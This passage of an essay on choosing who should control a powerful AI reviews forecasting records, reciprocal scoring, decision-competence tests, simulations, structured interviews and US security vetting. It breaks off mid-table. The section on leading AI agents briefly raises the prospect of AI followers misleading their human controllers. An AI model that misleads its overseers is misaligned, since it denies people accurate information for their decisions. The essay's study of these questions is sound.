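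Yellen came first with 0.52 and William Dudley of the New York Fed second with 0.45. Four officials who had mostly warned of inflation or overestimated growth came last, with scores between −0.01 and 0.07. Some former bankers and investors did well, while some of the most brilliant economists did poorly. Yellen scored 0.64 on both inflation and jobs but only 0.27 on growth, according to City AM's *Janet Yellen tops WSJ's Fed forecasters*.

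Robert Eisenbeis, an economist who had researched forecasting at the Atlanta Fed, criticized the exercise on the website Financial Sense. He pointed out that the marks were arbitrary, so a different scale would have given a different ranking. A growth forecast anywhere from about 0.7% to over 3% might have earned full marks. The reporters scored only ten statements by one highly ranked governor, Elizabeth Duke, but about 35 by Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed. Officials who said little about growth, the hardest of the three things to predict, tended to do better. Eisenbeis added that almost no forecaster in his own research had been consistently right over long periods.

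He concluded that the results deserved no weight, which goes a bit far. About 560 marks were usable, an average of 40 for each official. If an official's marks varied by about 0.8 around their average, luck alone would often produce a gap of 0.2 between two equally good forecasters. The gap between Yellen and Dudley is therefore no evidence that either was the better forecaster, but the gap of more than 0.5 between Yellen and the lowest scorer would be hard to explain by chance if the predictions were independent.

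The predictions weren't independent, because a single belief that the economy would stay weak could produce correct predictions of slow growth and low inflation in speech after speech. James Hamilton, an economist who reviewed the analysis for the newspaper, warned that the winners might not do so well in a period of strong growth and rising inflation. Such a period arrived in 2021, when Yellen was Treasury secretary. She described the risk of inflation as small and manageable. Inflation then rose to its highest rate in forty years, and in 2022 she said she had been wrong about its path. Her earlier score was evidence of how well she understood an economy with slow growth and low inflation.

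### The argument over Yudkowsky

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as close to certain. Some readers were inclined to adopt his estimate because he had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone and had originated many of the arguments. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) urged them to be careful, arguing that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology was at best mixed and that he tended to express dramatic views too confidently.

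Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's prediction that nanotechnology would soon threaten humanity with extinction, his expectation that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010, and his great confidence that AI would advance in a sudden local leap without much computing power. The first two were wrong. The third looks poor so far, since the leading systems have come from several companies gradually building up enormous computing power, although a sudden leap could still happen.

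Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and a list of someone's worst forecasts doesn't measure their overall accuracy. But the main objection in the replies was to Garfinkel's conclusion that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than anyone else who seemed smart and had spent a reasonable time on the subject. One critic agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but argued that because there are so many possible ideas about the future, the main benefit of deferring to someone is learning which ones to take seriously. The critic thought Yudkowsky was unusually good at finding those. Garfinkel's supporters answered that being an innovative thinker is different from having probabilities that others should adopt. In *later reflections* on the post, Garfinkel said he should have either dropped the overall claim about how much to defer or defended it more explicitly.

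One later forecast favoured Yudkowsky. In early 2022, he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano published their predictions about whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano and 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3%, the superforecasters' figure. All three scores are very poor, which shows how little anyone should conclude from a single question, but a list of forecasts that left this one out would be misleading.

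The critics also suggested that readers could adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence instead of giving his views less weight. That can work for an adviser. Mandel and Barnes similarly corrected the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, though they had 1,514 numerical forecasts and Yudkowsky's readers had a handful. Adjustment works much less well for a controller, who acts on their own probabilities before anyone else can correct them, so an original but overconfident thinker might be a bad controller despite being an excellent adviser.

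### The heads of AI companies

Nobody has published a fair forecasting score for the people now most likely to become controllers, but they do make public predictions. The four below had deadlines that passed by October 2026. Each is judged by the ordinary meaning of its words, with a source for whether it came true on time.

| Leader and date | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong on any demanding reading |
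| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | A drug designed by its sister company Isomorphic Labs would be in clinical trials by the end of the year | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for code in general, disputed for Anthropic |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

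In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best AI scored about 0.5% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people could solve. If AI had been smarter than every human in 2025, as Musk predicted, it would have done better. Musk didn't say how to measure "smarter", so someone could defend his claim by pointing to fields in which AI already beat everyone. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% for a newer model in September 2026, so his prediction may prove to have been a few years early rather than absurd.

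Hassabis's prediction was the easiest to check. No such trial had begun by the end of 2025, and the company moved its target to the end of 2026.

Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction had come true within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that its AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The two statements may count code differently, but the later one hardly supports 90% by the previous autumn, even at a company with every reason to use AI heavily. Whether Amodei looks like a better forecaster than someone who had predicted no change depends on how the question is written. That person would have been right about whether AI would reach 90% on time, but much further than Amodei from the actual share in 2026.

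Altman announced the goal of building an AI research intern and warned that OpenAI might fail to reach it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had succeeded, defining the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Outsiders could reasonably disagree about whether such a system meets the goal. Altman also directs the people who did the work and judged the result, so this success is better evidence of his ability to set achievable targets than of his foresight.

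The three failed predictions all put events too early, while the superforecasters' errors about AI mostly put them too late. Four predictions are far too few to rank four people, or to show that any of them forecasts badly. They also aren't a random sample. Musk's critics recall that in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis by the following year, and his admirers recall that experts once doubted his reusable rockets. A fair record would also include predictions too dull to be remembered.

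Vague forecasts make a fair record even harder to compile. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that imprecise forecasts can be difficult or impossible to judge afterwards. None of the four leaders gave a probability. Musk's missed forecast gets a Brier score of 0.30 if "probably" means 55%, and 0.81 if it means 90%.

The leaders also have commercial reasons to say that powerful AI is close. Predictions of rapid progress attract investors, customers and recruits, and even a warning of danger advertises how capable the product is. A leader who exaggerates in public may privately expect much slower progress. The public record then makes their judgment look worse than it is, and the exaggeration should raise questions about their integrity instead.

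Private forecasts would be more useful. Before a company trains or releases a model, its leaders have to guess how well the model will do on tests, when it will be ready, how much it will cost and whether outsiders will find a serious safety problem within a month. A board could collect sealed probabilities from each senior person on fifty such questions a year and have an outsider judge the outcomes. After two or three years the board would know who was habitually too hopeful about the company's own systems. It would also need to include some questions whose outcomes the leaders couldn't influence, since people who control a release date can make their own forecast come true.

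### From forecasting to deciding

Even an excellent forecasting record would leave much unknown about how well someone would decide as a controller. The correlation of 0.65 in the Good Judgment Project is between forecasting performance in one year and the next. The project didn't ask its volunteers to make the kind of decisions a controller faces, so its results don't show how well the good forecasters would have made them.

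Tournament organisers give forecasters clear questions with deadlines, while controllers have to work out which questions matter, and the important one may be one nobody has thought to ask. Forecasters can also choose their questions, and Tetlock advises them not to spend time on those so unpredictable that even sophisticated models do no better than random guessing. A controller may face several such questions at once and still have to act.

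Sometimes a reasonable forecast exists but the decision-maker never hears it. In 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, the chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds, and the invasion failed. He could have avoided the mistake without being a good forecaster, by asking what "fair" meant and perhaps what else he could do about Cuba.

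Forecasting scores also treat errors of the same size alike, although the damage an error does depends on the decision. In the earlier example, a team should disable its rivals' data centres if the chance that they are close and careless is above about 47%. Suppose the evidence supports 40%. One leader says 10% and waits. Another says 49%, which is much closer, and orders the attack. The second leader has the better expected Brier score, 0.25 compared with 0.33, but has given up 10 points of expected value and may have started a war.

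Dudley and Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed both scored well in the *Wall Street Journal*'s ranking, but they disagreed about what the Federal Reserve should do. Dudley concluded from the slow recovery that the Fed had given the economy too little stimulus. Fisher concluded from it that the stimulus wasn't working and that the economy needed less. Both could predict growth under the existing policy without knowing what a different policy would have done. Hilsenrath and Peterson also mention Arthur Burns, who had a reputation as a fine forecaster and led the Fed during the high inflation of the 1970s.

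A controller needs to know what would happen under each option, and can try only one. Tournaments include some conditional questions, such as whether a country will retaliate if its neighbour imposes sanctions, but organisers can score these only when the condition comes true. Even then, the neighbour may have imposed sanctions because it already expected no retaliation, so the outcome wouldn't show what would have happened if it had imposed them in other circumstances.

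A warning can hurt a forecaster's record if it leads to decisions that prevent the predicted outcome. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed, who had warned at different times that inflation might go too high or too low, scored 0.00. His spokeswoman objected that his warnings had helped to shape policies that prevented both. Her claim is hard to check, because the predicted problem doesn't occur whether people heeded the warning or it was a false alarm.

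## Tests that do not wait for events

Forecasting tournaments can't score some of the questions that matter most to a controller, such as what would have happened under the option not taken. Testers can instead grade the reasoning behind a candidate's forecasts, compare the forecasts with those of good forecasters, set problems with known answers, or put the candidate in charge of an imaginary town or crisis.

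### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast, which can be done without knowing the true answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

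The method also lets testers ask directly about cause and effect. Suppose forecasters estimate deaths in an epidemic with and without a government mask mandate. Someone who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when an epidemic is bad. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to imagine that the government imposes the mandate immediately and everything else stays the same. A second group of forecasters can answer that question even though events can't settle it. Testers could likewise ask how the risk of war would change if a team disabled its rivals' data centres tomorrow.

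In their first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group on a secondary measure.

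So people who try to match good forecasters end up about as accurate as people who try to be right. This finding is about incentives and doesn't show that the scores identify the best individuals. Some evidence that such scores can do so comes from a similar method, which scores each forecast against the average of a large crowd. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) presents this method as a way to evaluate forecasters before events occur. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, such scores are almost as good for this purpose as scores based on real outcomes.

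In their second experiment, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams didn't communicate, but the rank correlation between their estimates for 2020 was 0.83. Some of the rankings also fit later research, such as the low ranking for banning gatherings of more than 50 people.

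But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams were reading the same news and the same epidemiological models. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, and about 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. A forecaster who shared that optimism could have earned an excellent score for agreement.

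The more serious risk is that the method rewards people for hiding disagreement. In the researchers' model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. If α is the weight they give to the truth and π the weight they give to the prize, their best forecast is

*f* = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π).

The model assumes that forecasters have no reason to expect the others to see things differently. A forecaster's own estimate is then the same as the one they expect from the others, so the best strategy is to report it honestly. But a candidate might think a disaster has a 30% chance of happening and expect the other group to say 5%. If the candidate cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, the best answer is 7.5%. Of the 19 people who completed a survey after the COVID-19 experiment, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported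 something other than their exact beliefs, though they said the differences were small.

The choice of panel could determine who passes a test on AI questions. A candidate who shared the AI experts' view of extinction risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would look foolish to a panel of superforecasters, whose median estimate was about an eighth as high. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for such questions, because they cannot be scored objectively in time.

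A candidate could cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other group, so the testers should keep the groups anonymous. Private information is harder to deal with. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But large teams don't help when the information is secret. The head of an AI company who knew of an undisclosed flaw in its best model would score higher by answering as if the flaw didn't exist.

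Another shortcut is to test the skills that good forecasters have. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions, and reports that it explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. Telling the Future's summary puts the figure at more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone. Only the reasoning tasks give an immediate result, since the real questions take a month or more to resolve. One reasoning task tests whether people mistake 9 in 100 for a better chance than 1 in 10.

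Explaining 40% of the variance implies a correlation of about 0.63, which is excellent for such a short test. However, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. A third of known superforecasters scored no higher than the 75th percentile on the full test, so a strict cutoff would reject many good forecasters.

### Grading the explanation

People choosing between advisers often read their reasons and go with whoever makes the most sense. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works, using 55,463 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, each with a written explanation of at least ten words.

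The researchers wrote descriptions of sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted whether each would go with good or bad forecasts. For example, they expected people who consulted past cases to do better, and people who oversimplified to do worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every explanation 0, 1 or 2 for each pattern. A statistical model combined these marks into one score, which they tested on forecasts they hadn't used to build it.

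For a single forecast, the score correlated with accuracy at only 0.19. The correlation rose to 0.51 when the score was averaged over all of a person's explanations in a season, for people with at least ten. In a comparison across seasons, past accuracy was still the better predictor of a forecaster's later accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.55 for the explanations. But a tester can collect ten explanations in an afternoon, whereas a forecasting record takes months.

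Experienced forecasters had rated some of the explanations for usefulness, but their average ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the AI-based score on the same explanations. The raters favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. They also hardly penalised extreme confidence, one of the clearest signs of a bad forecast. A board that chose a controller partly for writing long, confident memos could easily make the same mistakes.

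Karvetski and colleagues then applied their scoring, without retraining it, to another study with different questions and people. The scores correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.46, compared with 0.33 for human ratings, though the human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts. These questions resolved in 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model can't have learned the outcomes in training.

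In both studies, the scores were much better at distinguishing the weakest forecasters from the rest than the good from the excellent. This is useful for choosing a controller, because avoiding a terrible judge may matter more than finding the best one.

The method's biggest weakness is probably that candidates can game it. The sixty descriptions are public, and any candidate could ask an AI to write an explanation that shows all the good patterns. The tournament forecasters had no reason to do this, so the correlations don't show how well the method works on people who try. Testers could make candidates explain themselves aloud in a supervised room, or use memos written before anyone expected an assessment. But staff may have written most of a chief executive's memos, and Karvetski and colleagues warn that even honest explanations can leave out the real reasons or invent them afterwards.

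### Decision-making puzzles

Other tests use problems with a right answer, or at least a consistent one. The best known is the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff introduced in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007). It originally had seven parts.

| Part | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Resistance to framing | Giving the same answer when a choice is described in terms of gains or losses |
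| Recognising social norms | Estimating how many of one's peers approve of some behaviour |
| Under- and overconfidence | Calibration on true-or-false questions |
| Applying decision rules | Picking the product that fits a stated rule |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that don't contradict each other |
| Path independence | Making the same choice when only the steps to an outcome differ |
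| Resistance to sunk costs | Abandoning a bad investment despite what it has already cost |

Strough, Parker and Bruine de Bruin explain that tests like this score how people make decisions rather than their results, because results depend partly on chance. A controller may make only one decision that matters, but a good process still makes a good outcome more likely.

To see whether the battery predicted real-life outcomes, the researchers asked people about bad experiences that better decisions might have prevented, from minor annoyances to bankruptcy. High scorers reported fewer. UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence* gives the correlation as 0.29, so the scores accounted for about 8% of the variation. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that the relationship remained significant after they allowed for intelligence, demographic differences and decision-making style. So the battery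 measures something besides intelligence, but its link to the experiences people reported is modest.

Even that link may not be entirely due to decision-making. The experiences were self-reported, and a mistake that would bankrupt a poor person may have little effect on a rich one. Bruine de Bruin (2018) also lists type 2 diabetes among the outcomes related to scores, and decisions are only one of the causes of that disease.

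Most candidates for controlling an AI would probably do well on the battery, so it would be hard to tell them apart by their scores. They could also prepare, since the tasks are public and anyone can learn in an hour that money already spent shouldn't affect a decision. Following that rule is much harder for someone who has staked a company on a plan, so a puzzle about an imaginary investment doesn't show whether a controller would call off an attack halfway through.

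### Running an imaginary town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner wanted to see how people cope when their decisions interact. In the experiments he describes in *The Logic of Failure*, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a computer model of a small town with a watch factory. They could change taxes, housing, wages and nearly anything else. Some left the town prosperous and others ruined it.

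The successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened and checked their theories. The unsuccessful ones tended to treat a first guess as the truth, and either jumped from one problem to the next or became absorbed in something trivial. In another simulation, set in an invented African region called Tanaland, many players improved food supplies and medical care and seemed to be doing well until the population outgrew its food supply. A controller's ban on rival AI projects might similarly look successful for years before the harm it did became clear.

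Dörner reported that intelligence tests hardly predicted who would do well in Lohhausen. This could mean that the simulation measured a separate ability, or that one run of a complicated game is too noisy a measure to reveal the correlation. A 2015 meta-analysis of many later studies, by Matthias Stadler and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance on such problems. Some evidence suggests that performance on these problems also predicts performance at work. In a 2011 study led by Daniel Danner, success at running a simulated shirt factory helped predict supervisors' ratings of employees even after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

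A candidate could do better simply by practising, because each simulation has fixed rules. Success in running a simulated town also depends on what the programmer thinks makes a town work. This causes little trouble in a simulated watch factory, because people understand the economics of a watch factory fairly well.

### From the army wall to the structured interview

Daniel Kahneman's unsuccessful assessments of Israeli officer candidates, which he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, also relied on a simulation. Eight candidates who didn't know each other, with all signs of rank removed, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. Neither they nor the log could touch the wall, and the log couldn't touch the ground. If they broke a rule, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up.

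Even after the training school told them how poor their predictions were, they went back to the wall and felt just as certain about the next group. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity. It is a particular danger in crisis exercises, because watching someone under pressure is so vivid that assessors may not feel the need to check their conclusions.

Kahneman then redesigned the army's interview for combat recruits. He chose six traits, wrote factual questions about each, and told the interviewers to score each trait before moving to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall mark. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, so did the overall mark, which suggests that intuition can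 be useful once the interviewer has collected the facts in a disciplined way.

Employers now call this a structured interview. Every candidate answers the same questions, and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with other ways to choose staff, using the combined results of many earlier studies. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures. It assumes that scores and job performance both follow bell curves, and that an employer takes the higher-scoring half of the candidates.

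| Method | Correlation with job performance | Below-average performers among those taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 36% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 37% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 39% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 40% |
| Assessment centre | 0.29 | 41% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 44% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 48% |

In an assessment centre, candidates spend a day or more on simulated work, such as sorting through a manager's inbox or handling an angry employee, while trained observers score them. The US Army has used a version to choose commanders. Assessment centres are much more elaborate than structured interviews but predict performance somewhat less well. The figure for interviews is an average, though, and Sackett and colleagues found that it varied widely between settings, with a correlation below 0.2 in some.

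These figures are lower than those in older textbooks because of a dispute about a statistical correction. Employers see only the performance of people they hire. If they hire by test score, the low scorers are missing from the data and the test looks less useful than it is. Researchers used to correct for this by raising the correlations, but they applied the same correction to studies of existing employees who had not been hired by the test. Sackett and his co-authors argue that this exaggerated the validity of many methods by 0.10 to 0.20. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) considers how employers should respond. Some researchers object that the new figures correct too little. If so, the figures understate the validity of cognitive tests in particular.

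Whoever is right, choosing a controller would probably be harder than ordinary hiring. Most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings of ordinary work, and no such ratings exist for pivotal acts. Candidates would also have passed many earlier selections, so they would differ less in ability than ordinary job applicants do. An interviewer could still use a structured interview to ask each candidate about a time when they had to abandon a plan they had publicly defended. Candidates could rehearse a flattering story, so the interviewer should check it with people who were there.

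### Leading a team of AI agents

Controllers would have to lead AI systems as well as people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, compared the two kinds of leadership using puzzles such as working out why a machine had broken down. In each puzzle, a leader and three followers all received different clues. The followers could talk only to the leader, who had to get their clues from them and divide 100 points of probability among five possible answers.

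Researchers randomly assigned each of 249 people to lead six human groups. Each person also led six groups of AI agents. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while a leader one standard deviation below average solved 10%. Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated with their scores with human followers at 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for measurement error. The corrected figure better indicates whether the two tests measure the same skill, but 0.67 is more relevant to selection because someone choosing a leader has only the uncorrected scores.

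Successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but didn't write significantly more. People who overrated their own performance were more eager to lead, with a correlation of about 0.3 for both kinds of team. If the same is true at AI companies, the people most eager to become controllers may be a little worse than average at knowing their own limits.

Weidmann and colleagues say they still have to check whether the test predicts success in real leadership jobs. Controllers would also have to deal with AIs that might mislead them, whereas the AI followers in the experiment had no reason to mislead anyone. A tester could give one follower a false clue, or have it argue confidently for the wrong answer, and see whether the leader noticed. The AI version cost $23 per person, compared with $114 for the human version, so testers could afford many variations.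 Candidates could also practise cheaply at home, and some might learn to ask a lot of questions without getting better at using the answers.

### A crisis exercise for a controller

A crisis exercise could test several parts of judgment together. The testers might tell a candidate, based on a single unreliable source, that a rival is weeks from a dangerous breakthrough. They could list two options but make a third available if the candidate asks, give a junior adviser important information, and introduce new evidence after the candidate has given an order. They would record whether the candidate questioned the source, found the third option, listened to the adviser and reconsidered the order.

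Existing games contain much of the necessary material. In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies and choose policies and research, while a facilitator decides what follows. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions and described destabilising races, international agreements that were hard to keep robust, and sudden crises that transformed the situation. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. RAND, an American research institute, has had players act as senior US officials responding to deadly cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controls.

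The organisers used these games to explore what might happen and to teach the players, and the games seem to do both well. But the organisers haven't published individual scores showing that people who played wisely made better decisions later. An assessor impressed by a player would therefore, like Kahneman at the wall, be relying on an impression that hasn't been shown to predict later decisions.

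One game per candidate would also be too few. If the puzzles that Weidmann and colleagues used were interchangeable, the two correlations they report imply that a leader's results on any two puzzles would correlate at only about 0.44. Luck probably matters more in a crisis game, which involves other players and a facilitator's rulings. Testers would need perhaps half a dozen games per candidate, which would be hard to schedule because the candidates would be among the busiest people in the world.

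The invented stakes are a harder problem. Players know that nobody will die if they order an attack, so they may be bolder than they would be in reality. But players in an assessment also want the job. Nearly all of them would guess that the assessors hope to see caution and consultation, and would behave accordingly for an afternoon. Longer games with little sleep, or scenarios in which caution is the wrong choice, might make this behavior harder to keep up, but neither would reproduce the temptation of actually having the power.

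The designers' assumptions limit the exercise even more. Designers have to decide whether the rival in the game was really dangerous, whether the attack worked and how the government reacted. One who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone would make waiting disastrous, and a sceptic would make attacking disastrous, so the same decision could pass one version of the exercise and fail the other.

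Designers may also penalise the originality they should be looking for. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper played a Middle Eastern enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise other things, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. He stepped down from his role. A facilitator might likewise overrule a candidate who found an unexpected way out of an AI crisis, if the rules of the exercise didn't cover it.

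Testers can reduce their dependence on any one designer by having people who disagree about AI each write several scenarios. If the same candidates did well both in scenarios where the rivals were dangerous and in those where the rivals were harmless, their success would depend less on sharing the designer's opinions. The testers could also give similar exercises to several hundred hospital directors, military commanders and heads of computer security, seal the scores, and wait until some of these people had faced a real emergency. That would take years, but it is the only way to learn whether people who do well in an invented crisis also do well in a real one.

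## Why vetting looks for loyalty and honesty

Governments already decide whom to trust with dangerous secrets and powerful positions, and they use hardly any of the tests described so far. In the United States, the main standard is the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), often called SEAD 4, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. Executive-branch agencies must apply them when deciding whether someone may see classified information or hold a sensitive position.

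### The thirteen guidelines

The standard does mention judgment. Adjudicators, the officials who decide each case, must weigh anything that bears on a person's loyalty to the United States, including information about honesty, discretion and "sound judgment". They do this under thirteen headings.

| Guideline | Examples of what can count against someone | Does the stated concern mention judgment? |
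| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Allegiance | Supporting sabotage, espionage or terrorism | No |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives or property abroad that create divided loyalties | No |
| C. Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport | Yes |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail | Yes |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the security form | Yes |
| F. Finances | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | Yes |
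| G. Alcohol | Drunk driving, drinking at work | Yes |
| H. Drugs | Failing a drug test | No |
| I. Psychological conditions | Impulsive or paranoid behaviour | Yes |
| J. Crime | A pattern of minor offences | Yes |
| K. Protected information | Keeping secret papers in an unauthorised place | Yes |
| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign government | No |
| M. Information technology | Entering a computer system without permission | No |

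Eight of the thirteen guidelines name judgment as a concern, but adjudicators infer poor judgment from debts, drinking, concealment and broken rules. None tells adjudicators to consider whether someone has made good decisions at work, so an adviser who had repeatedly persuaded presidents to start disastrous wars could meet all thirteen by staying sober, solvent and discreet. The guideline on finances probably comes closest, because it lets adjudicators excuse debts caused by a divorce or a lost job if the person acted responsibly. The guideline on personal conduct also lets them consider "questionable judgment" that the other guidelines don't cover, but its examples are things like leaking a client's secrets, disruptive behaviour and misusing an employer's time.

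Some of the guidelines cover honest mistakes. The guideline on protected information, which the Department of Energy also publishes, counts a violation against someone if it damages national security, even if they were only negligent. Adjudicators can excuse an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly, nothing leaked and there is no pattern. That is reasonable for carelessness with documents, but it wouldn't help with a controller who follows every rule and still attacks the wrong data centre.

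### Why a clean record means less for judgment

It is hard to establish how well the guidelines predict betrayal, because betrayal is rare. Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the Defense Department, counted 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. In the late 2010s about four million people were eligible for access to classified information.

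Some spies show the signs that the guidelines describe. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, drank heavily and paid cash for a $540,000 house. But Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years out of political conviction and had no comparable problems with drink or money. Cases like these can't settle whether the signs predict spying, because plenty of loyal people also drink or fall into debt, and their cases get little publicity. No government is likely to run a proper test, which would mean clearing applicants whatever the investigators found and then counting the traitors.

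Because spies are so rare, most people who show a warning sign may be harmless. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 will become a spy, and a certain sign appears in half of future spies and a tenth of everyone else. Only about one in 2,000 people with the sign will become a spy. Refusing them all would still halve the number of spies, and the directive requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so the government may think it worth rejecting many harmless applicants.

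Bad judgment about a pivotal act is probably much more common than treason, so a sign that is nearly useless for picking out an individual spy would be very useful for picking out a candidate with bad judgment. Suppose half of all candidates would decide badly, and another sign appears in half of those candidates and in a tenth of the rest. A candidate with this sign has an 83% chance of deciding badly. A candidate without it still has a 36% chance, whereas an applicant without the earlier sign has only a one in 18,000 chance of becoming a spy.

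The directive says there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. Lacking a positive test is tolerable for allegiance because nearly everyone is loyal, so adjudicators can presume loyalty until they find a reason to doubt it. They have no good grounds for presuming that a candidate would judge unprecedented decisions well. They also couldn't resolve every doubt about judgment against the candidate, because then nobody would pass.

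### Facts, purposes and other people's tests

Officials concentrate on misconduct partly because it leaves facts they can check. An investigator can get a credit report, a court record or a neighbour's account of a drunken fight. An agency that refuses someone may have to defend the refusal in a review, and "failed to file tax returns" is much easier to defend than "seems likely to misread a crisis". But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian intelligence office whose analysts put probabilities on their forecasts produced facts about one part of judgment that are easy to check. American agencies could do the same for many of their officials and consider the results before promoting anyone.

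Clearances also exist mainly to stop people from giving secrets away, and someone can keep a secret without being wise. That is a good reason to apply the guidelines to a clerk or a translator. But the directive also covers "sensitive positions", where someone could seriously harm national security without ever seeing anything classified. Commanding a powerful AI for the government would surely be such a position. Adjudicators would apply the same thirteen guidelines to candidates for it, although much of the harm could come from a decision made in good faith.

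The usual reply is that someone else has already checked the candidate's competence. A hiring manager chose the analyst, a promotion board chose the general, and the voters chose the president. The directive fits this division of labour, since it exempts the president, the vice president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from vetting. Whether the division makes sense depends on how well hiring, promotion and elections test judgment.

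### When a ruler prefers the less able candidate

Leaders may also avoid competence deliberately. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why. Able viziers, or chief ministers, are better at working out which of the ruler's enemies are likely to win, so they know best when to change sides. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the paper the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

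In a simplified version with invented numbers, a plotter asks the vizier for help. Three in ten plotters are strong and will overthrow the ruler if the vizier joins them, and the rest will fail whatever the vizier does. Joining a successful plot is worth 100 to the vizier, joining a failed one is worth −100, and staying loyal is worth 0.

| | Able vizier | Less able vizier |
| --- | --- | --- |
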